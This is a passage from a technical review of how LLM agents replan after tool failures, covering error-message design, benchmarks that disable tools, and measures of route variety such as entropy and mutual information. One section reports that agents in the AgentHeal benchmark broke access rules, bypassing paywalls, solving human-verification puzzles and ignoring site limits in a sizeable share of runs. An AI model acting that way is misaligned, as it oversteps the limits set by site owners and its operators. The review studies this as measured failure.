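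The table shows how often four of the models responded correctly, first with the plain error and then with the advice. The error stayed in the tool's reply in both conditions because where it appears in the conversation also affects behavior.

| Model | Transient: repeat | Fixable: correct the call | Unrecoverable: stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0% → 8% | 2% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98% → 98% | 98% → 93% | 2% → 10% |
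| Qwen3-32B | 32% → 55% | 23% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 33% → 100% | 38% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

With plain error messages, Qwen3-8B got the results one would expect from a model that stops after any failure. Llama-3.1-8B used the message to correct its arguments, but it also kept calling the tool when it should have stopped.

Qwen3-8B's score on fixable errors rose from 2% to 100% when the message included advice. The plain message already contained the value the model needed, and the advice added only an instruction to call again with that value. The model could therefore use the information but rarely did so unprompted. Woo and colleagues caution that scores with advice measure how well a model follows guidance, not how well it diagnoses errors by itself.

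### Messages that name a way forward

Feedback can have a large effect when it lists actions the agent could take. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) tested two models on 50 short text-adventure games. In each game, the model had four tries at submitting a plan of up to four commands. A program ran each plan and returned feedback if a command was impossible.

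| Feedback after an impossible command | Games won by Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won by Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location of the error and the rejected command | 18 | 9 |
| The same, plus a list of possible commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same, plus a list of possible commands, in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

The models did much better when the message added useful facts, but presenting the same facts in a different format made little difference. This is the pattern the test is designed to detect. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four tries to eight did not increase the number of games won with the original error message.

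However, the list also made replanning easier. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The feedback listed 12 possible commands, including one for taking the spork from the chest, and the model used that command in its next plan and won. It still had to choose the right command, but it didn't have to think of it.

In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) found a similar pattern with implicit failures in ToolMaze. Their software checks each tool result against patterns from normal runs. If it detects a violation, such as a negative price, it attaches a notice that names the problem and lists tools that may help. Across four models, the notices raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1%. In separate tests, notices without the list of tools performed no better than no notice, and restoring the list added 11.4 points.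 Extra diagnostic detail made no detectable difference, although the tests could have missed effects smaller than about 18 points.

After a notice, agents switched to a listed substitute in 48.6% of cases, called another tool in 33.5%, and retried in 14.0%. The monitor also raised occasional false alarms on tasks with no fault, a mild form of misleading diagnosis. Agents completed 74 of 114 such runs both with and without the monitor.

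Agents need an error message to name the next step for some obstacles but not others. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) compares messages for seven types of failure across five models. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. When the fault was in the agent's own call, such as a wrong format or a missing field, the recovery rate for every message was within four points of the rate for a generic failure notice. When the agent lacked a permission or had reached a rate limit, and the message gave only the cause, the agent ended its turn without a repair in at least 89% of trials. For missing permissions, naming the login tool raised the recovery rate to 53%, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue."

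Unsuitable advice could also reduce recovery. Some messages suggested a terminal command, a repair suited to a developer rather than to the agent. When the researchers had another model remove that suggestion, recovery rose by 37.5 points on average, to the same level as when the message gave only the cause. This is good evidence that the agents were using the messages, because bad advice would not have hurt an agent that ignored them.

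In other settings, knowing the cause is often enough for an agent to recover. In *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), agents mostly reacted to tool failures by retrying the same tool, which made up 44% to 76% of the runs after a failure, depending on the model. They could often recover once the researchers told them what was wrong with the tools, so the main obstacle was diagnosis rather than a lack of possible repairs.

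### When a raw error is enough

Richer messages do not always help. In *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (Prokopiou, Aidinis and colleagues, 2026), six models translated questions into Cypher, a language for querying databases of linked records. When a query failed, the model received either the database's raw error or a hint that another model call wrote after the query was checked against the database's structure. Across 1,917 corrections, the results matched the right answer exactly in 19.9% of cases with raw errors and 20.9% with hints. *CYGNET* (2026), also on Cypher, reports success rates of 87.6% with a plain verbal error and 89.0% with the most detailed feedback, which used about five times as many input tokens.

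One example from Prokopiou and colleagues suggests why a raw error can be enough. A model had used YEAR(), which does not exist in Cypher. Once an error identifies the function, a model that can write Cypher can probably find the replacement without more help.

Prokopiou and colleagues did not test retries without error text, so the benefit could have come from detecting the failure and trying again. *FMC* (2025) compares retries with and without error text in translating mathematics competition problems into a formal language. After the formal verifier rejected a first translation, 4 second attempts passed with its error message and 3 without it. The researchers suggest that the translation model may have struggled to interpret the verifier's messages, or that the rejected problems may have been ill-defined. But when a translation had failed a separate consistency check, feedback clearly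 raised the pass rate on the second attempt.

### What tool servers report

Outside controlled experiments, agents depend on whatever information a tool returns. In *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, Mehan (2026) audited 21 failures from ten MCP servers. Mehan caused them deliberately, for example by calling a nonexistent tool or passing the wrong type of value. The results contained fixed fields that ordinary software can read and text that a person or language model can interpret.

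| Information available | From fixed fields alone | With the text |
|---|---|---|
| The call failed | 18 | 21 |
| The general type of response needed | 8 | 19 |
| The specific cause | 0 | 19 |
| What needs repair | 0 | 18 |
| A complete, ready-to-use repair | 0 | 0 |
| Whether and when a retry is safe | 0 | 0 |

A language model reads the text, so in 19 of the 21 cases it would have had a specific cause to work with. In the other two, the message showed only that a lookup had failed, and the agent would have lost little by ignoring it. The audit is small, and one person did all the coding. Mehan also avoided causing rate limits, outages or half-finished actions, the failures for which information about safe retries matters most.

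Mehan then asked two small models to choose the right type of response to each failure. Adding a code for the cause to the error message did not help, possibly because most of the original messages already gave the cause in words. Llama 3.2, with 3.2 billion parameters, chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 trials without the code and 39 with it. Qwen 3.5, with 0.8 billion, chose it in 6 without the code and 5 with it. When the message also named the preferred response, Llama 3.2 chose it in at least 95 trials and Qwen 3.5 in at most 39.

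### When ignoring a message is a sign of a stereotyped response

An agent may respond the same way to different error messages because none of them contains the information it needs. In the text-adventure games, for example, the location of an error ruled out one command without suggesting another. An agent may also respond the same way because it doesn't need the message. With generic notices, agents in the MCP study recovered from choosing the wrong tool in 80% of trials, presumably because they could work out their own mistake, and fuller messages could hardly improve on that. In both cases, responding the same way to different messages is weak evidence of a stereotyped response.

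The evidence is stronger when three conditions hold. First, the messages differ in a fact that determines which available action will work. Second, the agent is failing, so it evidently has not learned that fact another way. Third, the same agent succeeds when told what to do, which shows it can carry out the repair. The tests of Qwen3-8B on fixable errors met all three conditions. The evidence from Gumaan's free-running tests is weaker because 18% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's actions were ordinary prose where the software expected a tool call. Some of its failures therefore reflect a lack of ability, regardless of the message.

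Sensitivity to messages is also limited evidence of replanning, because it could come from stock responses triggered by particular messages. If the message names a substitute tool, the agent does not have to find one itself, which is the part of replanning the tester most wants to observe. A stricter test would keep the substitute available but leave it out of the message.

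## Disabling the preferred tool and looking for an equivalent

To test whether an agent can find a substitute, the tester disables the tool the agent would normally use and leaves a functionally equivalent alternative without telling the agent what it is. An alternative is functionally equivalent if it gives the same result from information the agent already has. Repeating the failed call can't succeed, so an agent that completes the task must have found an equivalent. What this shows about replanning depends on whether the equivalent is a single tool or a longer chain of steps.

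### An equivalent tool or an equivalent chain

Suppose an agent for an online shop has an order number and needs the number of the refund that the shop paid on it. The shop's software offers three routes:

| Route | Information at each step |
|---|---|
| Preferred tool | Order number → refund number |
| Equivalent tool | Order number → refund number |
| Equivalent chain | Order number → return request → return review → refund number |

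If the preferred tool fails, the agent can replace it with one call to the equivalent tool. If the tester disables that tool too, the only route left takes three steps. The agent has to look up the customer's return request, use it to find the shop's internal review of the return, and use the review to find the refund. Neither the user's question nor the failed tool involves return requests or reviews, so the agent needs two new subgoals, each useful only because it leads to the next step.

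An agent could find the one-step substitute by calling the remaining tool whose name or description is most similar to the disabled tool's. It can follow this rule after any failure, without considering why the substitute will help. The rule wouldn't lead it to the detour, because a tool that looks up return requests doesn't resemble one that looks up refunds. Completing the detour is therefore stronger evidence of replanning, though not conclusive, since the agent may have learned this particular chain from other shops' software.

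Language models rely on surface features when they choose tools. In *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), editing only a tool's description made GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B use the tool up to ten times as often. In *BiasBusters* (2025), most models choosing among tools that do the same job favored either particular tools or particular positions in the list, and rewording the prompt changed the favorites without removing the bias. So an agent that switches to the right substitute may have picked it because of how its description was worded or where it appeared in the list.

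Success at one-step substitution is also weak evidence of skill at planning. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Planning Benchmark*, replaced a tool's output with an error in 300 partly completed tasks, added one alternative tool, and asked models for the next action. Qwen3-VL-235B switched to a replacement tool in 77.7% of cases and GPT-5 in 76.3%. But on a separate set of tasks, where the models had to write a complete plan in advance, GPT-5's plans were correct 74.5% of the time and Qwen3-VL-235B's only 21.8%.

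### A backup for every question

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic test of whether agents can find a backup when a tool stops working. The benchmark has 830 questions about databases and a library of 4,450 functions. Each question has at least two solutions that share no functions, and none needs more than three steps.

To answer one question, the agent must find the salaries of everyone who reports to a manager with a given first name. function_987 returns them directly from the manager's name. The agent can also get them in two steps, using function_985 to turn the name into an employee number and function_986 to turn that number into the list of staff and salaries. The researchers created these alternatives from an existing collection of questions and database queries. They kept the queries that contained a smaller query and made separate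 functions for the whole query and its parts. The numbered names don't describe what the functions do, so the agent has to search a catalog of descriptions.

The software disables the first useful function that the agent calls, whichever solution it belongs to. The agent then receives an error stating that the function is unavailable and that it should try a different one. All five models lost more than a third of their accuracy:

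| Model | No function disabled | First useful function disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Newer models have since replaced all five, so these scores don't show how well current agents perform. Within the model families that Wang and colleagues tested at several sizes, larger models were generally more accurate, but they did not handle the loss of a function any better. Accuracy still fell by about a third when the researchers added clarifying hints for two models, so ambiguous questions don't explain the drop.

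The errors suggest that finding a backup was harder than using it. For GPT-4o, 52.6% of failures occurred because a needed function never appeared in the agent's search results. In another 24.6%, the function appeared but the agent never used it. The agent failed to combine the functions properly in 8.6% of failures, and in 14.1% it tried the right function but gave up before using it correctly. Search failures were the largest category for every model, at 53% to 66%.

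To test the role of search, Wang and colleagues removed the search tool and put the functions directly in the prompt. When the prompt listed only the three relevant functions, disabling one lowered Qwen 2.5's accuracy only slightly. The loss grew as the researchers added irrelevant functions. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed on 211 questions with three functions in the prompt and on 510 with 81. The share of its failures in which it overlooked the right function rose from 33% to 55%, although that function was always in the prompt.

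Backups that needed several calls were generally no harder than those that needed one. GPT-4o succeeded in 37.3% of cases with a multi-call backup and 39.9% with a single-call backup, while Llama 3.1 70B succeeded in 40.0% and 14.5%, respectively. However, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of calls, because the agent's first choice determined which kind of backup remained. An agent that began with function_987 had to use the multi-call chain, while one that began with function_985, which is part of that chain, had to find function_987, which it may already have missed in its first search.

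Wang and colleagues also made the questions unsolvable by giving agents only irrelevant functions. Llama 3.3 often gave up before its turns ran out, but Qwen 2.5 generally kept trying. The same persistence would look like determination on a solvable question, so the number of attempts is poor evidence that an agent is making progress toward a new plan. In the solvable version, successful runs were shorter than failed ones.

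### Blocked tools in a large library

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *PlanBench-XL*, tested ten models, most of them newer, on longer chains. The benchmark has 1,665 tools and 327 tasks set in an online shop, each of which needs at least five tool calls. In one task, the agent receives the ID of a delivery attempt and has to find the account that paid for the purchase. One valid route takes eight calls and passes through the shipment, the order, the return request, the return review, the refund, the payment authorization and the payment attempt. This route includes the three-step detour described earlier.

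The agent sees only the tools that its searches return. It has 100 turns, and each search, tool call or final answer uses one. It can search forward for tools that accept information it has, backward for tools that produce information it wants, or for tools that do both. Only 185 of the tools work properly. Another 925 are unreliable variants whose descriptions include a warning, and the remaining 555 are replacements for blocked tools.

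When a search would return a blocked tool, the software leaves it out and returns one or more replacements. There are three kinds:

- Some fail explicitly, with a message such as "endpoint unavailable".
- Some fail implicitly, with a value such as a refund status of "tuna".
- Some are misleading tools that do a related but different job, such as returning the status of the order instead of the refund. Their descriptions are accurate.

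The descriptions of the tools that fail explicitly or implicitly match the original tool's in meaning and style, so an agent that chooses by surface similarity can pick a broken tool. At least one working route always remains, and the agent is told in the prompt that a solution exists.

Even without blocks, six of the ten models solved fewer than 20% of the tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, at 77.06%. GPT-5.4's accuracy depended heavily on which routes the blocks left open:

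| Routes left open | GPT-5.4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| All | 51.90% |
| One, of any length | About 30% |
| Only the longest | 11.36% |

The fall from 51.90% to 11.36% combines the effects of having fewer routes and a longer route. The fall from about 30% to 11.36% is the better measure of the effect of route length, because most routes are blocked in both cases.

Of the three kinds of block, implicit failures reduced accuracy most for all four models in that comparison. In tests that mixed the three kinds, agents that called an implicitly failing tool passed the bad value on to another tool 42.2% of the time. They never passed on an error message, but they sometimes searched for tools that used the output the failed tool should have produced, as if the call had worked.

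Misleading tools made up at most 3% of the replacement tools that any model called, and GPT-5.4 never called one. The agents evidently read the tool descriptions, since matching names alone would not have ruled these tools out. This is still weak evidence of planning, because an agent could reject them just by matching the wording of a description to the information it needed.

### Choosing the wrong tool after finding the right one

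Liu, Lin and colleagues examined the failed runs for calls that made no progress, meaning they produced no new information needed on any valid route. In 78.0% of these cases without blocks and 71.1% with them, the agent had already retrieved a tool that would have made progress but chose something else.

Forgetting explains some of these errors. When tools were blocked, 63.6% of the unproductive calls used recently retrieved tools, while in 43.2% of cases a useful tool had been retrieved more than two searches earlier. But after an agent had gone off course, a useful tool reappeared in its recent results in 53.4% of cases with blocks, and the agent often still failed to choose it.

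This seems to conflict with *Hell or High Water*, where the needed function usually never appeared in the search results, but the two studies use different search systems and measures. PlanBench-XL matches each request to a type of information and returns every working tool that fits, except the blocked ones. A run counts toward the 71.1% if the agent has found any one tool that advances the task, even if it has not found the rest of the chain. In both studies, agents often failed to use a suitable tool that they could already see.

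To choose well, an agent has to consider what a tool's output will let it do next. Searching backward from the goal is one visible sign that it is doing this. In the refund example, suppose ten tools can use each piece of information and ten tools can produce it. An agent that searched only forward would face 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 three-call sequences. If it also searched one step backward from the refund, it would find ten tools that produce refund numbers, and it could compare their inputs with the results of the 100 two-call sequences that start from the order.

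Agents generally searched forward more often than backward. In the tests without blocks, Llama 3.1 8B made about 17 forward searches for each backward one, and Qwen3-14B made about 14. They solved 0% and 0.92% of the tasks, respectively. Across the ten models, the relative frequency of backward searches correlated with accuracy at 0.80. That fits the idea that success depends on working from the goal, but stronger models are better at many things, and the study did not test whether making a model search backward would help it.

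### Forcing the agent to continue

An agent may fail after a block because it stops too soon. Liu, Lin and colleagues tested this by intervening whenever an agent was about to finish with an incorrect answer. They told it that its answer appeared to be wrong and that it should continue exploring if needed, up to five times per run.

Most models gained less than five percentage points and stayed far below their accuracy without blocks, even though the intervention used the answer key to tell the agent that it had failed. The small gain suggests that most agents had not abandoned a workable plan too early.

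The models also had characteristic ways of failing when blocked. Excluding runs that failed for formatting reasons, GPT-5.4 ended 80.6% of its failed runs by stating that it could not find the answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash ended 85.1% of its failed runs with continued, fruitless searching, and Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong value in 71.7%. These patterns mostly stayed the same when the kind or severity of the block changed. This is a form of stereotyped behavior, but it concerns how a model ends a failing run, so it doesn't show that the model's earlier moves followed a fixed fallback sequence.

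### Limited search or missing replanning?

GPT-5.4's poor results on the longest routes could mean that it fails to replan and keeps trying variants of its original approach, or that it tries to replan but cannot find or carry out a plan that long.

Longer workarounds will fail more often even if the agent has no difficulty changing plans. If an agent has an 80% chance of getting each step right, and the steps are independent, it will complete a one-step substitute 80% of the time, a three-step one 51% of the time (0.8³), and an eight-step one 17% of the time (0.8⁸).

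In PlanBench-XL, accuracy generally fell as the shortest route became longer, even without blocks. The decline was sharper with blocks, which might mean that changing plans adds difficulty. But the blocks also introduced broken tools that looked like working ones, and a longer route gives an agent more chances to call one.

A cleaner control would use the same detour in three versions of a task:

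| Version | What the agent encounters | What it has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Detour named | The preferred tool fails, and the tester lists the detour's tools in order | Carry out the detour |
| Detour from the start | The detour is the only route, and nothing fails | Find the detour and carry it out |
| Detour after a block | The preferred tool fails, and the tester gives no hint | Drop the original plan, find the detour and carry it out |

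Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent succeeds in 40% of runs when the detour is the only route from the start and in 38% after a block. Changing plans barely lowers its success rate, so its problem is with long routes in general. If the figures are 80% and 38%, it can find the detour but usually fails to do so once it has begun another plan. Runs in which the agent is told the detour show whether it can carry out the steps at all. The tester should also allow extra turns after a block to make up for those the agent has already used.

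Published experiments cover parts of this comparison. In *Hell or High Water*, Qwen 2.5 lost little accuracy when it had only three functions to consider, so it could change plans when there was almost nothing to search. Liu, Lin and colleagues checked that even a weak model, Qwen3-8B, could use their search system. It solved 86% of tasks that needed one tool, but none of the full benchmark tasks. It failed the full tasks with nothing blocked, so sticking to a blocked plan cannot explain those failures.

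These results suggest that the agents failed more because they had trouble searching for and choosing among possible steps than because they couldn't change plans. Failure on a long detour is therefore weak evidence that an agent runs through fixed retries. A shortage of time or tools doesn't fully explain the difficulty, since forcing agents to continue helped only a little and they had already found useful tools. They often failed to recognize which step led toward the goal, which is part of planning.

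### Checking that the substitute serves the original request

A substitute for a blocked web page can be almost right, unlike a refund number, which is either right or wrong. *AgentHeal* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested whether web agents replace a blocked source with one that still answers the user's request. The blocks include dead links, login pages, paywalls and server outages, and they last for the whole run, so the agent can't get through by retrying.

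Suppose a user asks for a figure from the published version of a research paper, and the publisher's page is behind a paywall. The agent may find three kinds of substitute:

- A copy has the same content, such as the published version in a university's repository. The agent should use a copy if it can reach one.
- Another version, such as an early draft, may contain a different figure. The agent may use it only if no copy is available, and it must tell the user about the difference.
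- A look-alike has a similar title or topic but is a different work, or has no trustworthy origin. The agent should reject it.

If only look-alikes remain, the agent should give no answer and explain what blocked it, or ask for help if the user alone can open the source.

Liu, Sun and colleagues prepared 225 requests in three variants in a simulated web, without changing the wording of the request. In the first variant, the original source is available. In the second, it is blocked, but the agent can reach a copy or another version. In the third, it is blocked and no acceptable substitute exists. Copies contain the correct value, while every other version and look-alike contains a different one, so the researchers can tell from the answer which source the agent used. The general search engine usually returns look-alikes first. Finding a valid substitute requires a specialized service, such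 as a web archive, and takes 4.2 steps on average.

Across thirteen models, success averaged 89.4% without a block and 43.7% with one. Half of the blocked tasks have no valid substitute, so an agent that always gave up and correctly explained why would score about 50%. Only five models did better than that. The overall score can also hide very different behavior:

| Model | Success on all blocked tasks | Found a valid source when one existed | Reported correctly when none existed |
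|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 57.8% | 52.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 56.9% | 27.6% | 88.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 55.8% | 48.7% | 78.2% |
| MiniMax-3.1-Flash | 27.1% | 42.7% | 19.1% |

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 had almost the same overall success, but DeepSeek found a valid source nearly twice as often, and Haiku was better at identifying cases where none existed. MiniMax-3.1-Flash found a fair number of valid sources but seldom reported correctly when there were none. An agent that accepts any plausible substitute will sometimes be right, so a tester needs the unsolvable variant to judge whether the agent checked that the substitute was valid.

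The agents did better on 180 recorded blocks from real websites, where they found a valid source in 70.1% of recoverable cases, compared with 35.2% in the simulation. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 95.5%. Liu, Sun and colleagues attribute the difference partly to agents being able to find some real pages by searching for an exact title or document identifier. Surface matching works well for such pages, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of replanning.

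Adding the access rules and a checklist for the final report to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's prompt also raised its success on the simulated blocked tasks from 57.8% to 70.7%. The agent found a valid source in 62.7% of recoverable cases, up from 52.0%. Part of its original shortfall therefore came from lacking or not applying the standard for an acceptable substitute.

These scores are an imperfect measure of replanning because they also depend on whether agents follow the access rules. The rules forbid agents from bypassing paywalls, solving human-verification puzzles or ignoring a site's limits on automated access. Agents broke them in 11.0% of the simulated runs and 17.7% of the real-website runs, and MiniMax-3.1-Flash broke them in 42.1% of its real-website runs. AgentHeal counts every such run as a failure, even if the agent obtained the right information, so an agent that fails for getting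 around a paywall may still have replanned effectively.

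## Measuring the variety of routes tried after a failure

An agent that never gets past a block may have made the same call twenty times or tried twenty different routes. Measures of variety distinguish these cases. The simplest measure counts repeated calls, while more demanding ones account for which routes worked and which obstacle the agent faced. Most are weak evidence of replanning on their own, because an agent can vary its moves at random and a good planner may hardly vary them.

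### Counting repeated calls

The repetition rate is the share of calls after a failure that match the failed call in both tool and arguments:

*R* = (calls identical to the failed one) / (all calls after the failure).

If an agent makes ten calls after "write failed" and four of them are the original write, *R* is 0.4. Researchers use several variants, such as the share of runs with at least one repeat or the share with three calls in a row to the same tool. Figures from different variants are not comparable.

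Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, shows how much the definition matters. Six models attempted 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, such as a file system and a trading service, for a total of 1,920 trials. Most trials included one injected fault. "Loud" faults are explicit failures and "quiet" ones are implicit. The table shows how often an agent made three or more consecutive calls to one tool after the fault:

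| Fault | Same tool, any arguments | Same tool, same arguments |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Missing tool | 12.5% | 1.1% |
| Renamed parameter | 17.6% | 1.8% |
| Plausible but wrong value | 22.2% | 0.8% |

The agents nearly always changed the arguments, so the 22.2% figure is not a rate of blind retrying. Some of these calls may have been sensible corrections, and others may have been part of the task, such as moving three files one after another. Kraishan does not give the same rate for trials without a fault, so the share of these calls that the faults caused is unknown. Each fault also occurred only once, so a retry could be the right move.

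Less repetition did not mean better recovery. Agents returned to the same tool least often when a tool was missing, but that was also the fault they recovered from least. They reached the same final state as in a fault-free run in 39.9% of those trials, compared with about 60% for each of the other faults. (Two fault-free runs of the same task agreed in only 63.3% of cases.)

Studies of software-engineering agents have linked repetition to failure more directly. Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, examined 40 runs from each of three bug-fixing agents. They labeled each pair of consecutive actions and counted a pair as a repetition if the two actions were identical.

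| Agent | Repetitions in successful runs | Repetitions in failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0.0% | 7.3% |

They also grouped actions into categories, such as searching, writing a fix and running tests, and looked for common four-action sequences. RepairAgent's failed runs often contained several fixes in a row, while its successful runs alternated between writing fixes and examining or explaining the code. In its failed runs, 6.5% of actions showed little or no influence from the previous result, compared with 0.9% in successful runs.

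These agents used older models, including GPT-3.5 for RepairAgent, and only about ten runs per agent succeeded. It is also unclear whether repetition causes failure or results from it. Repetition wastes steps, but an agent that cannot fix a bug may repeat itself because it has run out of ideas. RepairAgent's failed runs averaged 40 steps, the limit, and its successful runs averaged 22.

The length of a run also affects any raw count. In *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025), failed runs were on average 12.6% to 82.5% longer than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. Longer runs give an agent more chances to repeat a call and to try something new, so testers should compare rates or fix the number of steps. Length may be a weaker sign of failure in newer models. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), Claude Sonnet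 4.6's successful and failed runs on business-software tasks had broadly similar numbers of calls, although slightly more failed runs went beyond 30 calls.

Repetition can be reasonable when results are noisy. Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, gave five models a fixed budget of noisy, simulated laboratory measurements. Retesting a promising candidate helps show whether its high reading was luck. Three models overdid this and spent most of their budget on repeat tests, while another relied too heavily on single readings. Providing a list of untried candidates reduced the repeat testing, so the three models had been repeating themselves partly because they had not come up with new candidates. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that repetition can also depend on whether the software prompts the agent for one step at a time or a full plan.

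### Deciding when two routes are the same

To count distinct routes, the tester needs a rule for when two sequences of actions are the same route. Comparing their text can mistake a reworded retry for a new route, or miss a real difference between similarly worded actions. Gumaan's small model, for example, kept repeating a faulty call with fragments of the error message added, which changed the text but not the route. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) gives an example of the second error, in which "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but lead to different places.

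A better rule removes the differences that don't matter to the task and compares what remains. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training*, wrote such rules for three environments:

- In BabyAI, where an agent moves through rooms and handles objects, they delete turns that cancel out, such as a left turn followed by a right turn.
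- In BabaIsAI, a puzzle game, they delete moves that change nothing and pairs of moves that return the agent to where it was.
- In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they ignore the wording of searches. Searching for a "blue coated steel end table" is the same step with or without a hyphen in "blue-coated". Refining a search after inspecting a product and refining it after turning to the next page of results are different routes, even if the agent buys the same item.

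Under the WebShop rule, two runs also count as different if the agent buys different items or options. That suits a study of successful purchases, but it can overstate the variety of methods. For example, an agent that always searches once and buys the first result would seem to use a new route whenever the first result changed.

Grouping can also be too coarse. In *Entropy-Based Observability for AI Agent Behavior* (Arigbabu, 2026), two agents built with different models and software had identical variety scores because the logging format had reduced every run of both agents to the same five planning steps.

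For the report-saving task, a sensible rule would group actions by the change they make. Saving to the second drive is one route regardless of the file name, and creating the missing folder is another. The tester should choose the rule before looking at the results, because splitting or merging routes afterward can produce almost any amount of measured variety.

### Entropy and novelty

The number of distinct routes treats a route that an agent uses once the same as one it uses in half its runs. Entropy takes these proportions into account. If the agent uses route *x* in a proportion *p*(*x*) of its runs, the entropy is

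*H* = −Σ *p*(*x*) log₂ *p*(*x*).

The result is in bits. It is 0 if the agent always uses the same route, 1 if it divides its runs equally between two routes, and 2 if it divides them equally among four.

Arigbabu applies the formula to individual actions, to tools, and to whole sequences of actions. The results can differ widely for the same agent, because an agent can look varied within a run and still be completely stereotyped across runs. Suppose a block makes all four moves fail in the fixed fallback sequence from the report-saving example. Each move makes up a quarter of the agent's actions, so the action entropy is 2 bits. But every run follows the same sequence, so the sequence entropy is 0.

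Variety is also different from novelty. A move is novel if the agent hasn't already tried it in the current situation. Every move in the fixed fallback sequence is novel, although the sequence is the same every time. An agent that keeps alternating between creating the folder and renaming the file has an action entropy of 1 bit, but tries nothing novel after its second move.

Software outside the model can make an agent's actions more varied. Gurjar and colleagues built a system that, when it decides to explore, prompts the model for several possible actions, discards any already used at the current observation, and picks from the rest. On a set of text-based cooking games, this raised the score of a small model, Qwen-2.5 7B, from 31.43% to 45.5%. The improvement shows that avoiding repeats can help, but it provides little evidence about whether the model understood why earlier moves had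 failed, because the novelty came partly from a filter.

Variety also depends on settings such as sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks less likely words. Raising the temperature tends to increase entropy without giving the model any new information about the obstacle. Arigbabu therefore treats entropy as a description rather than a score. Low entropy may reflect focus or rigidity, and high entropy may reflect useful exploration or indecision.

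### Counting only the routes that work

An agent can raise its entropy by failing in many different ways. Ko and colleagues avoid this by counting only successful routes. For a task with *K* runs, in which the agent succeeds by *U* distinct routes, the effective strategy diversity is

ESD = *U* / *K*.

A second version takes into account how evenly the agent uses these routes. If *H* is the entropy over the routes in successful runs, then

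H-ESD = 2^*H* / *K*.

The term 2^*H* is the number of equally common routes that would produce the same entropy. Suppose an agent saves the report in 12 of 20 runs, using the second drive in six, freeing space in three and compressing the report in three. Its ESD is 3/20 = 0.15. The entropy is 1.5 bits, so its H-ESD is 2.83/20 = 0.14. If it had used the second drive in ten runs and each of the other routes once, its ESD would still be 0.15, but its H-ESD would fall to 0.09.

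Both measures combine success with variety, so they can be misleading. An agent that succeeds in all 20 runs by the same route has an ESD of 0.05, while one that succeeds in only three of 20, each by a different route, has an ESD of 0.15. On a BabyAI task that asks the agent to go to an object, the small model that Ko and colleagues started with succeeded in 76% of runs and had an ESD of 0.55. After two stages of training, its success rate rose to 90% and its ESD fell to 0.15.

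ESD also depends on the number of runs. An agent that knows three routes can score at most 0.15 in 20 runs and 0.03 in 100, so ESD scores are comparable only between agents with the same number of runs.

### Matching moves to causes

None of these measures takes the obstacle into account. Suppose the cause of "write failed" is equally likely to be a full disk, a missing folder or a locked file, and the agent can respond by using the second drive, creating the folder or choosing a new file name. Three agents with different policies would score as follows:

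| Policy | First repair | Entropy over repairs | Mutual information with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Always creates the folder | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Random flailing | Picks any of the three with equal chance | 1.585 bits | 0 bits |
| Fitted response | Uses the second drive for a full disk, creates a missing folder, renames a locked file | 1.585 bits | 1.585 bits |

Entropy distinguishes the fixed response from the other two, but gives random flailing the same score as a perfect fit. Mutual information measures how much knowing the cause reduces uncertainty about the agent's move. For causes *C* and moves *M*, it is

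*I*(*C*; *M*) = *H*(*M*) − *H*(*M* | *C*),

where *H*(*M* | *C*) is the average entropy of the moves when the cause is held fixed. Under random flailing, the moves are just as unpredictable once the cause is known, so *I* = 1.585 − 1.585 = 0. Under the fitted response, the cause fully determines the move, so *I* = 1.585 − 0 = 1.585. This is the maximum for three equally likely causes, since log₂ 3 = 1.585.

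Mutual information extends the distance measure from two causes to any number, but it falls quickly when the agent sometimes picks a repair that doesn't fit the cause. If the agent picks the fitting repair 70% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time, *H*(*M* | *C*) is 1.181 bits and the mutual information is only 0.404 bits, about a quarter of the maximum. Because an agent that is usually right can still get a low value, the tester should also report how often each repair followed each cause.

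Like the distance, mutual information doesn't show whether the moves were correct. An agent with a learned, cue-triggered repertoire could also score 1.585 bits once it had checked the disk and the folder, so a high score rules out only fixed and random responses to these obstacles.

Kraishan's benchmark nearly allows this calculation, because the same agents faced four kinds of fault on the same tasks. But it records whether the agent's next action differed from the failed one, not whether the change suited the fault. For example, repeating the same call after a brief timeout is sensible, but this measure would count it as a failure to replan.

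### When mutual information can be trusted

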